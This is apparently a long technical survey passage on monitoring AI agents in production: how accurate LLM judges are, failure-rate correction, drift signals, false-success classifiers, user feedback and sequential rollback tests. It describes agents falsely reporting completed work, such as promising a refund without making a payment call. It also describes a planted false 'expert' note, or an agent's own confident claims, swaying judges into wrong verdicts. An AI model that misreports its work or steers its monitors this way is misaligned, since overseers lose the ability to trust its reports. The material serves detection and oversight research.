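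A judge with access to evidence may not rely on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave tools to four judges, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each judge first graded a run three times, and the majority grade became its verdict. The team then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and the judge graded the run three more times.

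A one-sentence note citing an "expert" verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the run because the "expert" had failed it. In 67% to 75% of such reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then adopted the note's verdict. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

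The wording of the note mattered most. Claiming that a fault was present influenced the judge much more than asking it to check for one. The note still had about half its usual effect when it appeared inside the trace as one of the agent's own messages, so an agent's confident claims might also sway a judge that has tools. On four of the five datasets, it was easier to persuade the judges to fail good work than to pass bad work.

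When a detector that uses little compute selects sessions for a judge that uses more, the judge may simply agree with the detector if its prompt mentions the flag. Leaving the flag out of the prompt avoids this. Brown and colleagues also tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful reversals but never eliminated them, and also discarded some helpful corrections.

### Where judges agree with people

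Judges do much better on narrow questions that they can answer from the conversation. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe judges at Nubank, a financial company whose agent answers questions about card deliveries. Three operations analysts labeled each conversation, and the majority decided the correct answer. An optimization program then rewrote the judge's prompt repeatedly to bring its verdicts closer to these labels. The table gives the judge's accuracy on conversations that the program had not used:

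| Question about | Always giving the more common answer | Handwritten prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Check of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The team considers a few hundred labels enough to build one such check. Teams should measure a judge before using it, since the handwritten prompt did worse on customer input than a program that always gives the same answer. The 88.9% for that question is the least certain figure in the table because it comes from only about 27 test conversations.

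Nubank also compared its judges' scores with customer satisfaction across released versions of the agent. Customers gave better ratings to versions in which the judges found fewer failures. This suggests that the scores track something customers care about, but it can't validate them for silent failures, because Nubank asks for the rating right after the conversation, when a customer who was falsely promised a refund may still be satisfied.

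A judge that grades single checklist items accurately can be much worse at grading a whole task. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop software, a judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items. Its verdict on the whole task matched theirs in only 95 of 120 cases (79%), because one wrong item can reverse the overall result. A program that read the application's exact state matched people in 113 cases, whereas the judge saw only part of what happened on screen and had to infer the rest.

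Results from Meta support the same conclusion. Luo and Gao measure a judge by its recall minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Meta's panel of judges had been in use for over a year, and the usual measurements of its parts looked acceptable. When auditors first checked its verdicts on live conversations, the panel scored −0.022 at detecting failures caused by the agent, which is no better than chance. The human reviewers who worked alongside the panel had made up for its poor detection.

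After repeated audits and revisions, the panel reached 0.550, compared with 0.611 for the human reviewers. The panel scored higher than the reviewers at detecting that a business had not supplied the necessary information (0.686 compared with 0.553). Luo and Gao suggest that language model judges may suit this question because it requires searching a business's data systematically. They report no confidence intervals. Because several parts of the system changed at once, the figures don't show which change helped.

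### Estimating the true failure rate

The share of sessions that a judge flags includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures, so it is not the failure rate. If both error rates are known, a standard formula can correct for them. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

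Specificity is the share of good runs that the judge does not flag, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Flags come from real failures and from good runs:

flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and flags 128 of 1,000 sessions. The true rate is then (0.128 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.7, or 4%. Of the 128 flagged sessions, 32 are real failures and 96 are false alarms, and the judge misses another 8 failures. The uncorrected rate of 12.8% is about three times the true rate. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers instead of failures, so recall and specificity are swapped in their formula.

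The denominator is the number Luo and Gao use to measure a judge. It was about zero at Meta's first audit, and no correction can recover a failure rate from a judge whose flags carry no information. The formula can also produce a negative rate if the judge flags a smaller share of sessions than its false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, sets such results to zero. For an operator, such a zero means that failures are too rare for the judge to measure, though some may still occur.

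Recall and specificity are also estimates, and the uncertainty can be large. In one example by Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels produce a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, which is still too wide for an agent that fails 4% of the time. If the shop measured its judge on 100 failed and 100 good runs, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give a failure rate of roughly 0% to 12%, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number of sessions. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because it applies to the 96% of runs that are good.

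Labeling 1,000 random sessions would narrow the range to about 1% to 7%. But counting the failures in those sessions, without any judge, would give a narrower range of about 3% to 5%. For rare failures, a corrected judge therefore saves work only if the shop can reuse the labels for many days of traffic, which requires the judge's accuracy to stay the same.

### When the judge's accuracy changes

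A new version of the agent can change the judge's accuracy even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a new version writes more confident closing messages and fails in 6% of sessions, up from 4%. Because the messages are convincing, the judge's recall falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 8%. The judge now flags 11.1% of sessions instead of 12.8%. If the shop still uses the old recall and specificity, the formula gives a failure rate of 1.6%, so failures appear to have fallen by more than half although they rose by half.

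Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology exam questions, and other models judged the answers. With the judge Gemma 4 31B, recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.181 for one model's answers and 0.528 for the other's. A comparison that used a single estimate of the judge's accuracy for both models confidently favored the wrong model. Any mismatch between the estimate and the judge's real accuracy is divided by recall plus specificity minus 1, so a weak judge magnifies the error.

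The remedy is to label a sample of conversations from each version separately. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge only to refine it. In simulations, PPI++'s confidence intervals remained reliable as the judge's accuracy on the two models diverged, while the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared labels became worse than no correction. PPI++ also needs labels for each version, and these accumulate slowly in a canary release with little traffic.

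Luo and Gao recommend measuring the judge again after any change to the product, the traffic, the labeling guidelines, the judge's prompt or its underlying model. Changes in traffic are the easiest to miss because they can happen without anyone at the company doing anything. For example, a holiday season with many gift returns could expose the judge to cases that were rare in its labeled sample.

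### What human reviewers see and where they go wrong

Reviewers need the same evidence as the judge. Someone who reads only the chat would accept the false refund, just as the customer did. The reviewer also needs the tool calls, the policy in force at the time and preferably the state of the records after the session.

At Meta, the first reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, which reduces the risk that the reviewer will simply adopt it. If the two agree, their answer becomes the final label. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both answers and the judge's reasons. Senior annotators audit a sample of the decisions. If the judge and the first reviewer make the same error, the conversation does not go to the stronger reviewer, so finding the error depends on the audits.

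Luo and Gao compared people, judges and this combined process on whether two agents had completed their tasks:

| Agent | Accuracy, judge alone | Accuracy, reviewer alone | Accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The combined process did best for both agents. The figures for agent A are consistent with a sample of as few as 78 conversations, so chance could explain part of the difference. For the same agent, the auditors found that almost half of the conversations marked as completed by reviewers working alone had not been.

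Companies therefore have to check their reviewers too. Meta mixes conversations with known answers into the reviewers' normal work without announcing them. On one product, these controls led to an investigation that raised recall for missing business information from 0.24 to 0.81. Later, the reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the audit altogether. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not as proof that it was perfect.

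Reviewing only flagged sessions leaves recall unknown, because reviewers never see the failures the judge missed. In the example with 1,000 sessions, the 872 unflagged ones contain 8 failures. A reviewer who read 100 of them at random would find about one, which is too few to estimate recall well. Finding 100 failures in random traffic would mean reviewing about 2,500 sessions, which would take more than 200 hours at an assumed five minutes per session.

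People reading the output can still find problems that no rubric covers. In Wu's personal-assistant system, a person looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures.

### Cost and privacy

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that few companies can afford to record and grade everything. It cites computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones among the false alarms. Reviewing an agent can be even harder, because a reviewer needs to know banking to tell whether a bank's agent made a defensible decision or a discriminatory one.

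They recommend closer monitoring for agents that can do more damage, and lighter sampling for the rest. A two-stage design can also reduce computation. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect policy violations in model outputs. It cut the extra computation they require from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the small share that the light check flags. This design depends on the light check having high recall, because the heavier check never runs on what the light one misses.

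Traces can contain addresses, account balances and medical details, so each additional reader adds privacy risk. Nubank masks direct identifiers and sensitive financial fields before analysts or outside models see a conversation. It limits access by role and time, and its contracts forbid model providers from training on the data. But masking can remove the evidence of a failure. If a program replaces every address with the same placeholder, the reviewer can't tell that the agent gave one customer another customer's address. Replacing each address with its own consistent code would let the reviewer see that the two addresses differ.

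### How many teams grade live traffic

In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025, 37.3% of all respondents run evaluations on live traffic, rising to 44.8% among those with agents in production. About 89% of all respondents have some way to observe what their agents do. Many companies therefore have traces that would reveal silent failures but do not grade them.

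LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for observing and evaluating agents, so it benefits when people believe teams need more evaluation. The survey's respondents are also not typical of companies in general, since 63% work in technology and about half work in companies with fewer than 100 people. The survey does not report what share of traffic the teams grade or whether they have measured their judges' accuracy.

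*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of the surveyed teams have people check outputs, 52% use LLM judges and 42% use fixed rules. These figures cover evaluation during development as well as in production, so they don't show how many teams grade live traffic. In the study's interviews, every team that used a judge also used human reviewers. Some sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the others. Teams interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly wanted automated evaluation but still depended mainly on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert assessment.

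## Warning signs in tool-call patterns, wording and user behaviour

A shop that can afford to grade only 1,000 of its 20,000 daily sessions can still compute simple statistics on all of them. Ordinary code can count the steps in a trace, find repeated calls and compare wording without calling a model. These statistics indicate that a run is unusual or resembles earlier failures, which helps the shop choose the traces to grade, but they do not establish whether a result is right.

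Each signal responds to some failures and misses others:

| Signal | Failures that move it | Failures that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and tokens per task | Loops, long detours, giving up early | A false refund claim after the usual two lookups |
| Repeated identical calls | Loops and fruitless retries | A wrong result that the agent accepts the first time |
| No write call | A claimed refund without a payment call | A refund of the wrong amount or against policy |
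| Mix of tools over a week | A new version that stops using a tool | A fault that was already there in the comparison week |
| Wording of the agent's messages | A change in how often the agent claims success | A false claim worded like a true one |
| User repeats or corrects a request | Misunderstandings and visible errors | A false claim that the user believes |

The wrong gene count from the misnamed filter moves none of the six, because both the run and its answer look normal.

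### Run length and repetition

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests such signals on 660 τ-bench runs by an agent based on a small Llama model. The agent failed 596 of them, mostly by stopping before the task was done. Step count separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.716, and transcript length did so with an AUROC of 0.640.

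The second figure combines domains with different results. Length scored 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing runs were longer, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where they were slightly shorter. An alert for long runs would therefore do worse than guessing on the retail tasks. An operator needs to compare a run's length with earlier runs of the same kind of task.

A detector of repeated cycles reached 0.670. It has little to detect when an agent gives up, because an agent can give up without repeating itself.

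The best single signal came from Naagarajan and Streif, who recorded the model's internal activations before each step and measured how far they were from the average of successful runs. This signal scored 0.787, but only an operator with access to the model's internals can use it. The score fell to 0.624 when the researchers excluded every run with a tool error, which brings the test closer to truly silent failures. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did.

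Failures of agents that operate websites are also hard to detect from their visible steps alone. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes predictors that use only these steps to stop failing runs early. When wrongly stopped runs were limited to 20%, the predictors detected about 44% of failures on each of two benchmarks.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher numbers. The team, mostly from IBM, collected traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant and computed 16 features for each trace, including the number of steps, tokens and tool calls. A classifier trained on labeled traces was right 98% of the time on the first system and 95% on the second. A method trained only on normal traces was right 96% and 90% of the time.

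Much of this success comes from how the traces were labelled. A trace counted as anomalous if it left the path an expert had laid down, called any agent or tool more than once, or contained an error. The step and tool counts partly restate those rules. A run that followed the expected path but gave a false answer counted as normal, so the study does not measure how well the method finds such runs. The classifier and the method trained on normal traces still missed the same 13 of the 438 anomalous stock-market traces in the test. These tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a call or causing an error.

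### Choosing traces for review

A weak detector can still improve the selection of traces for human review. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) wrote rules to flag rephrased requests, near-duplicate messages, demands to "talk to a human", repeated calls and tool calls without a usable result. They selected 100 τ-bench traces with these rules, 100 at random, and 100 from conversations with at least ten user messages. Three annotators judged whether each trace would help a developer improve the agent, without knowing how it had been chosen.

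The annotators found 82% of the rule-selected traces useful, compared with 74% of those selected for length and 54% of those selected at random. The difference between the rules and the length filter could be due to chance. The rules seemed to help most on runs that had reached the correct final state, where these simple checks found some corrupt successes. Among those runs, 67% of the rule-selected traces were useful, compared with 41% of the random ones, often because they revealed a policy violation or inefficient tool use.

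Strong successes also counted as "useful", so a useful run was not necessarily a failed one. A language model played the customers. Chen and colleagues state that their rules will miss runs that are fluent and unremarkable but factually wrong.

### Changes from one week to the next

Some faults are easier to detect across thousands of runs than in a single run. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes 12 measures of how an agent's behavior changes between time windows. Three concern tool calls. The first compares how often the agent uses each tool. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of calls into another. The third compares the values the agent passes to its tools, and could detect a change from `vp` to `vice_president` in a search filter.

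Suppose the shop's agent made 1,000 tool calls last week: 600 order lookups, 300 policy lookups and 100 payments. This week it made 630, 320 and 50. If nothing had changed, we would expect about 75 payments in each week. A chi-squared test adds up the squared differences from the expected counts, each divided by the expected count, and gives 18.0. If the calls were independent, chance alone would produce a value at least this large about once in 8,000 comparisons. Calls within a session are related, so the real chance is higher, but the drop in payments would still deserve attention.

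The test cannot identify the cause. The agent may have started promising refunds without issuing them, or fewer customers may have asked for them. Running the old and new versions on the same week's traffic, as in a canary release, removes most of this uncertainty. This comparison would still miss a fault that both versions share.

### Classifiers trained on words and calls

The rules so far need someone to decide in advance what is suspicious. Advani instead trained classifiers to learn the difference between false and genuine successes in τ²-bench traces:

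1. A program splits each closing message into single words and pairs of neighboring words, such as "been processed", and keeps up to 30,000 of them.
2. It gives each word or pair a value that rises with its frequency in the message and falls with the number of other messages that contain it. This weighting is called TF-IDF.
3. A learning algorithm receives these values along with the correct labels. Logistic regression learns one weight for each word or pair and adds them up. XGBoost builds 300 small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
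4. The trained classifier gives each new trace a probability of false success.

For AppWorld, Advani used the same method on the sequence of API calls. A "word" is then a call such as `GET_amazon_cart`, and a pair is two consecutive calls. The AUROC depended on how much the test runs resembled the training runs:

| Test runs | τ²-bench, logistic regression | τ²-bench, XGBoost | AppWorld, XGBoost |
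|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, tasks may recur | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.972 |
| Tasks not seen in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| Agent models not seen in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| Domain not seen in training | 0.696 | 0.665 | not applicable |

A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better on new τ²-bench tasks (0.827). The XGBoost classifier takes about 1.2 milliseconds per trace on an ordinary processor, compared with about four seconds for a judge. At that speed, the classifier could score the shop's 20,000 daily sessions in about 24 seconds.

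The two columns for new tasks measure different things. The 0.83 on τ²-bench measures how well the classifier separates false successes from genuine ones, which is what an operator needs. The 0.95 on AppWorld measures how well it separates false successes from failures the agent admitted, which an operator can already identify. Advani did not test the AppWorld classifier on genuine successes.

The τ²-bench score may also be inflated. Every false success in the data contains a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been", because Advani used those phrases to label it. Genuine successes did not have to contain one, so a classifier could score higher by learning the labeling rule. Two checks suggest that this does not fully explain the score. Removing the 30 most important words and word pairs changed the AUROC by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924.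 But the first check used randomly selected test runs, and the second probably did too, so the classifier may have recognized tasks that agents often fail.

Another experiment suggests that the classifier does not closely track whether a claim is true. Advani tested it on 50 traces of honestly reported failures that GPT-4o had rewritten to claim success, and the false claims moved only 10 traces over the classifier's threshold.

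### Many reads, no write, then a claim of success

The AppWorld classifier's most predictive features make sense. GET calls read data, while POST calls usually change something. The best predictors of a false success were sequences of mostly GET calls, such as repeated requests for a user's payment transactions, followed by a report that the task was complete. Repeated attempts to place an order predicted an honest failure, in which the agent seems to have noticed that the order had not gone through.

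The shop's missing refund shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The agent made two lookups and promised a refund but never made a payment call. A program can catch this without a trained classifier by flagging every run where the agent claims a change but no call to a tool that makes changes succeeds. The check is nearly exact, because a task that requires a change can't succeed without such a call.

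The rule depends on knowing whether the task requires a change. If a customer only asks when an order will arrive, the agent needs no write call, and a correct answer should not raise an alarm. The rule also misses agents that write the wrong thing. False success accounted for 94.5% of the failed runs with an explicit status in the music app Spotify and 65.2% in the shopping app Amazon. Advani suggests that false claims of success are easier to make when a task is mostly reading, whereas a missing order or payment is harder to hide.

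### Classifier and judge at the same review budget

If reviewers have time for a fixed share of all traces, the useful comparison is how many false successes each method puts in front of them. Advani compared the τ²-bench XGBoost classifier with the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message:

| Share of traces flagged | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
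|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

False successes were much more common in the judge's test set, so the classifier and the judge can be compared directly on false-alarm rate but not on recall or precision. At the 10% setting, the false-alarm rates calculated from the figures are about 5% of good runs for the classifier and about 8% for the judge. The classifier also found far more false successes.

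Its 72% is probably too high for new tasks. The three settings in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.9, closer to the result for randomly selected runs than to the 0.83 for unseen tasks. If one run in 100 were a false success, only about 12% of flags would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate. Advani recommends using the classifier to select traces for review, not as a monitor that acts by itself.

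The two methods find partly different cases. Combining them, with three quarters of the weight on the classifier, raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

### Moving to a new domain

A classifier trained on airline conversations learns about reservations and cabins, which are of little use in a shop. When Advani trained on one of these domains and tested on the other, logistic regression fell to about 0.69. Adding labeled examples from the new domain helped it steadily but made XGBoost worse:

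| Labeled examples added per class | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.736 | 0.565 |
| 25 | 0.761 | 0.542 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.827 | 0.538 |

Advani attributes the decline to XGBoost fitting the few new examples too closely. The simpler method is better for an operator with little data.

Reviewers would have to read around 1,000 random traces to collect 100 false successes at the rate found in the airline and retail domains. A database check can supply the labels instead, but a team that can run this check on every session has less need for a classifier. The classifier is more useful where confirming the outcome is slow or expensive.

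Wording also changes with the models. A classifier trained on traces from two 2024 models scored 0.73 on the newer τ²-bench traces. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far a run's text was from that of successful runs. The AUROC of this measure fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. A shop would therefore have to retest a text classifier whenever its model or customers change.

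### What users do when something goes wrong

Users can notice problems that don't show up in any tool-call statistic. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, with the students' ratings and notes on whether they had achieved their goal. Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for single exchanges. But about three in five conversations had a follow-up, and flagging them all would catch 80% of the reported failures while also flagging 56% of the good conversations.

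*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) distinguishes users who repeat or rephrase a request, say that the answer is wrong, supply a correction, or ask for missing information. A correction doesn't always indicate a fault, since someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a requirement. A model judged that 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its verdicts.

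Combining user signals with signals from the agent's own behavior helps predict failures. *TRACER* (2026) describes a predictor that uses both. Removing the user signals cut its advantage over the best alternative method by about 70%, and removing the agent signals cut it by about 85%.

Users rarely give explicit ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated 0.6% of the turns, in about 2% of the conversations. A language model classified the wording of about 7% of turns as negative, and people who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 85% of them. Classifying wording covers far more conversations than ratings do, but it requires a model call for each message. *Feedback by Design* (2026) adds that ratings and short comments mostly record acceptance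 or rejection, so they give little information about what went wrong.

When customers rate 2% of sessions, ratings arrive too slowly to judge a new version. A canary with 1,000 sessions a day and a 4% failure rate has 40 failures a day. If customers rated failed sessions as often as others, they would rate fewer than one of those 40 on average.

Users are also least likely to complain about silent failures. The customer who believes the refund is on its way has no reason to rephrase the request or give a bad rating. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. The students rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, even though they reported that 23.1% had failed. Conversations with a factual error averaged 3.57, compared with 2.80 for those in which ChatGPT misunderstood the request. Ojewale and colleagues suspect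 that some students noticed only part of the error. Errors that the students missed completely do not appear in the data.

When users do complain, their complaints can reveal problems that a judge misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's complaint, then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. A judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint preferred the fixed one in 34% of cases for a larger model and 54% for a smaller one. These figures are uncertain because another model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human reviewers on the real conversations was low.

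## Turning a quality score into an automatic rollback trigger

Once the shop has a quality score for its live sessions, its rollback rule can use that score instead of the share of requests without a server error. The rollback itself works as before. The hard part is distinguishing a bad release from random variation, since even a healthy agent gives a wrong answer in some sessions (4% in the shop's case).

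The shop should settle six things before the release starts, because someone who chooses them after seeing the scores could justify either decision:

| Part of the rule | A choice for the shop | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of sessions with a wrong answer, using one fixed version of the judge and rubric | A judge update that looks like a worse agent |
| Comparison group | The old version's sessions during the same hours, with customers assigned at random | A holiday rush that looks like a bad release |
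| Sample | Every canary session and 1,000 of the old version's sessions each day | A random 10% sample, which contains only 100 canary sessions a day |
| Limit | A difference between the versions that chance would rarely produce | A fixed score limit that a moderately worse release never crosses |
| Waiting time | Until both groups are large enough to reveal the smallest difference that matters | Approval of a release because nobody has found a problem yet |
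| Action | Set the canary's traffic to zero and page an engineer | An alert that nobody acts on overnight |

LaunchDarkly's *When to add online evals* (2025), a tutorial from a company that sells release-control software, gives the example of a fixed limit that alerts the team when accuracy drops below 0.7. If the shop scored right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0, a release that lowered the average from 0.96 to 0.94 would stay far above that limit. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends basing the first limits on the agent's current scores and tightening them as its record improves.

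A single average can also hide a fault that affects one kind of request. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality in one of six topics. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the drop, while one that tracked each topic separately often did. But tracking five quality measures separately for six topics creates 30 opportunities for a false alarm, so Li's monitor requires 30 times as much evidence to trigger any one alarm.

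### How many sessions the canary needs

Suppose a release raises the share of wrong answers from 4% to 6%. The canary handles 1,000 of the shop's 20,000 daily sessions. A standard formula gives the number of graded sessions that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the old and new versions. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so two equally good versions would appear different in 5% of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.06, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,860 sessions per group.

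A judge with a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would flag 12.8% of the old version's sessions and 14.2% of the new version's. Using these rates in the formula raises the requirement to about 9,300:

| Grading | Old and new rate | Sessions per group | Wait if the shop grades all canary sessions | Wait if it grades 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 4% and 6% | 1,860 | 2 days | 19 days |
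| Judge | 12.8% and 14.2% | 9,300 | 9 days | 93 days |

The judge's errors reduce the measured difference from 2 percentage points to 1.4, which doubles the required sample size. Its false alarms also add random variation, which multiplies that size by another 2.5.

The size of the fault matters even more. Detecting a rise in the failure rate to 5% would take about 6,700 correctly graded sessions per group, but detecting a rise to 24% would take only about 40, which the canary collects in an hour. A quality score can therefore trigger a rollback of a disastrous release almost as quickly as an error alert can, but it is slow to detect a moderate decline.

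The canary's customers receive the additional wrong answers until the test has enough data. The release would cause about 37 of them if every session had a correct grade, and about 1,900 if the judge graded 10% of sessions.

Common advice allows much less time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if pass rates or user satisfaction decline. At 5% of traffic, the shop would have 2,000 canary sessions after 48 hours. If it correctly graded all of them and 2,000 sessions from the old version, the test would have an 83% chance of detecting the rise from 4% to 6%. If the judge graded them instead, the chance would be about 25%. Rolling back after any decline, without a test, would not help, because an equally good release would score lower by chance about half the time.

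### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the test is run once. A team worried about a release checks every day, and each check is another chance for a random dip to appear significant. If the shop ran the test daily for 20 days and acted on the first significant result, two equally good versions would appear different about 25% of the time.

Repeating a standard test after every session raises even more false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports 100 simulated comparisons of two identical versions at Netflix, with up to 5,000 observations each. Two standard tests, repeated after every new pair of observations, raised 64 and 57 false alarms. A sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, raised none.

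Li found the same effect with the scores of LLM judges. In simulated streams without a change, Li tested for a drop in quality by comparing recent scores with a baseline after each new observation. This test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams for one dataset and 67% for another. Li calls it the industry default but does not cite a survey of what companies use.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test demands stronger evidence, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the team looks. One way to build such a test is as a series of bets against the release:

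1. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. After each wrong answer from the canary, it multiplies the stake by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5.
3. After each correct answer, it multiplies the stake by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98.
4. If the stake reaches 20, it rolls the release back.

If the canary's failure rate is still 4%, the bets are fair, because 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.979 equals 1. By Ville's 1939 theorem, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If the failure rate has risen to 6%, the stake tends to grow and reaches 20 after an average of about 660 correctly graded sessions.

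This is far fewer than 1,860 mainly because the bets test only for an increase and treat the old version's 4% as exactly known. If difficult requests pushed both versions to 5% for long enough, the stake would reach 20 even if the new release was no worse than the old one. Comparing the canary with the old version's current sessions avoids this problem but takes more data.

Lindon and colleagues make that comparison, and at 1,860 observations per group their formula gives a margin of error about twice as wide as that of a one-look test. Their method still detected two faults in Netflix's player quickly, taking 65 seconds to find a slower start of playback and 11 seconds to find a bug that stopped some titles from playing. They estimate that Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer.

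This speed depends on a large number of playback events, which need no grading. The shop's canary finishes one session about every 86 seconds, so it might not finish any in the 65 seconds Netflix needed. Netflix's system also alerted developers in these cases rather than rolling back automatically.

### The CUSUM chart

An agent can get worse without a release, for example when the company that hosts the model updates it or a tool starts to return different data. The shop then doesn't know when to start a test. A stake that began months ago may have shrunk almost to zero while the agent was performing well, and would take a long time to recover.

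The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of change detection to language models and traces it to a 1954 paper by Page. After each graded session, the shop updates one number:

S = max(0, previous S + step)

The step is the logarithm of the factor in the betting test, which is +0.405 for a wrong answer and −0.021 for a correct one. The shop raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay, which is approximately:

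delay in sessions = h / information per session

The information per session is the average step after the change. At a failure rate of 6%, it is 0.06 × 0.405 − 0.94 × 0.021, or about 0.0045. With a limit of 5, the alarm comes about 1,100 sessions after the change, and a false alarm occurs about once in 40,000 graded sessions.

| | Correct grades | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step after a failure or flag | +0.405 | +0.104 |
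| Step after any other session | −0.021 | −0.016 |
| Information per session | 0.0045 | 0.00085 |
| Delay with a limit of 5 | about 1,100 sessions | about 5,900 sessions |

If the shop has the judge grade 1,000 random sessions a day across the whole service, it will notice the decline after about six days. By then, the agent will have given about 2,400 extra wrong answers. With the judge's grades, the shop could lower the limit to about 3.6 and get false alarms no more often than it would with correct grades and a limit of 5. This would shorten the delay to about 4,200 sessions.

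These figures assume that the shop knows what the rate was before the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical charts are impractical for free text because they need a known or simply modelled starting distribution. Reducing each session to a yes-or-no grade leaves only one rate to estimate, but that rate still changes with the mix of customers. In Li's simulations, a relative of CUSUM called Page–Hinkley rarely raised false alarms after calibration on 60 streams without a change, but it detected a subtle change in the judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

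CUSUM can also work inside a single run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it to add up how surprising an agent's behavior is and raise an alarm before the run ends.

### When the judge changes instead of the agent

A drop in the score can mean that the agent got worse or that the judge became stricter. If the judge runs on another company's model, that company can update it without notice, and the trigger might then roll back a healthy release.

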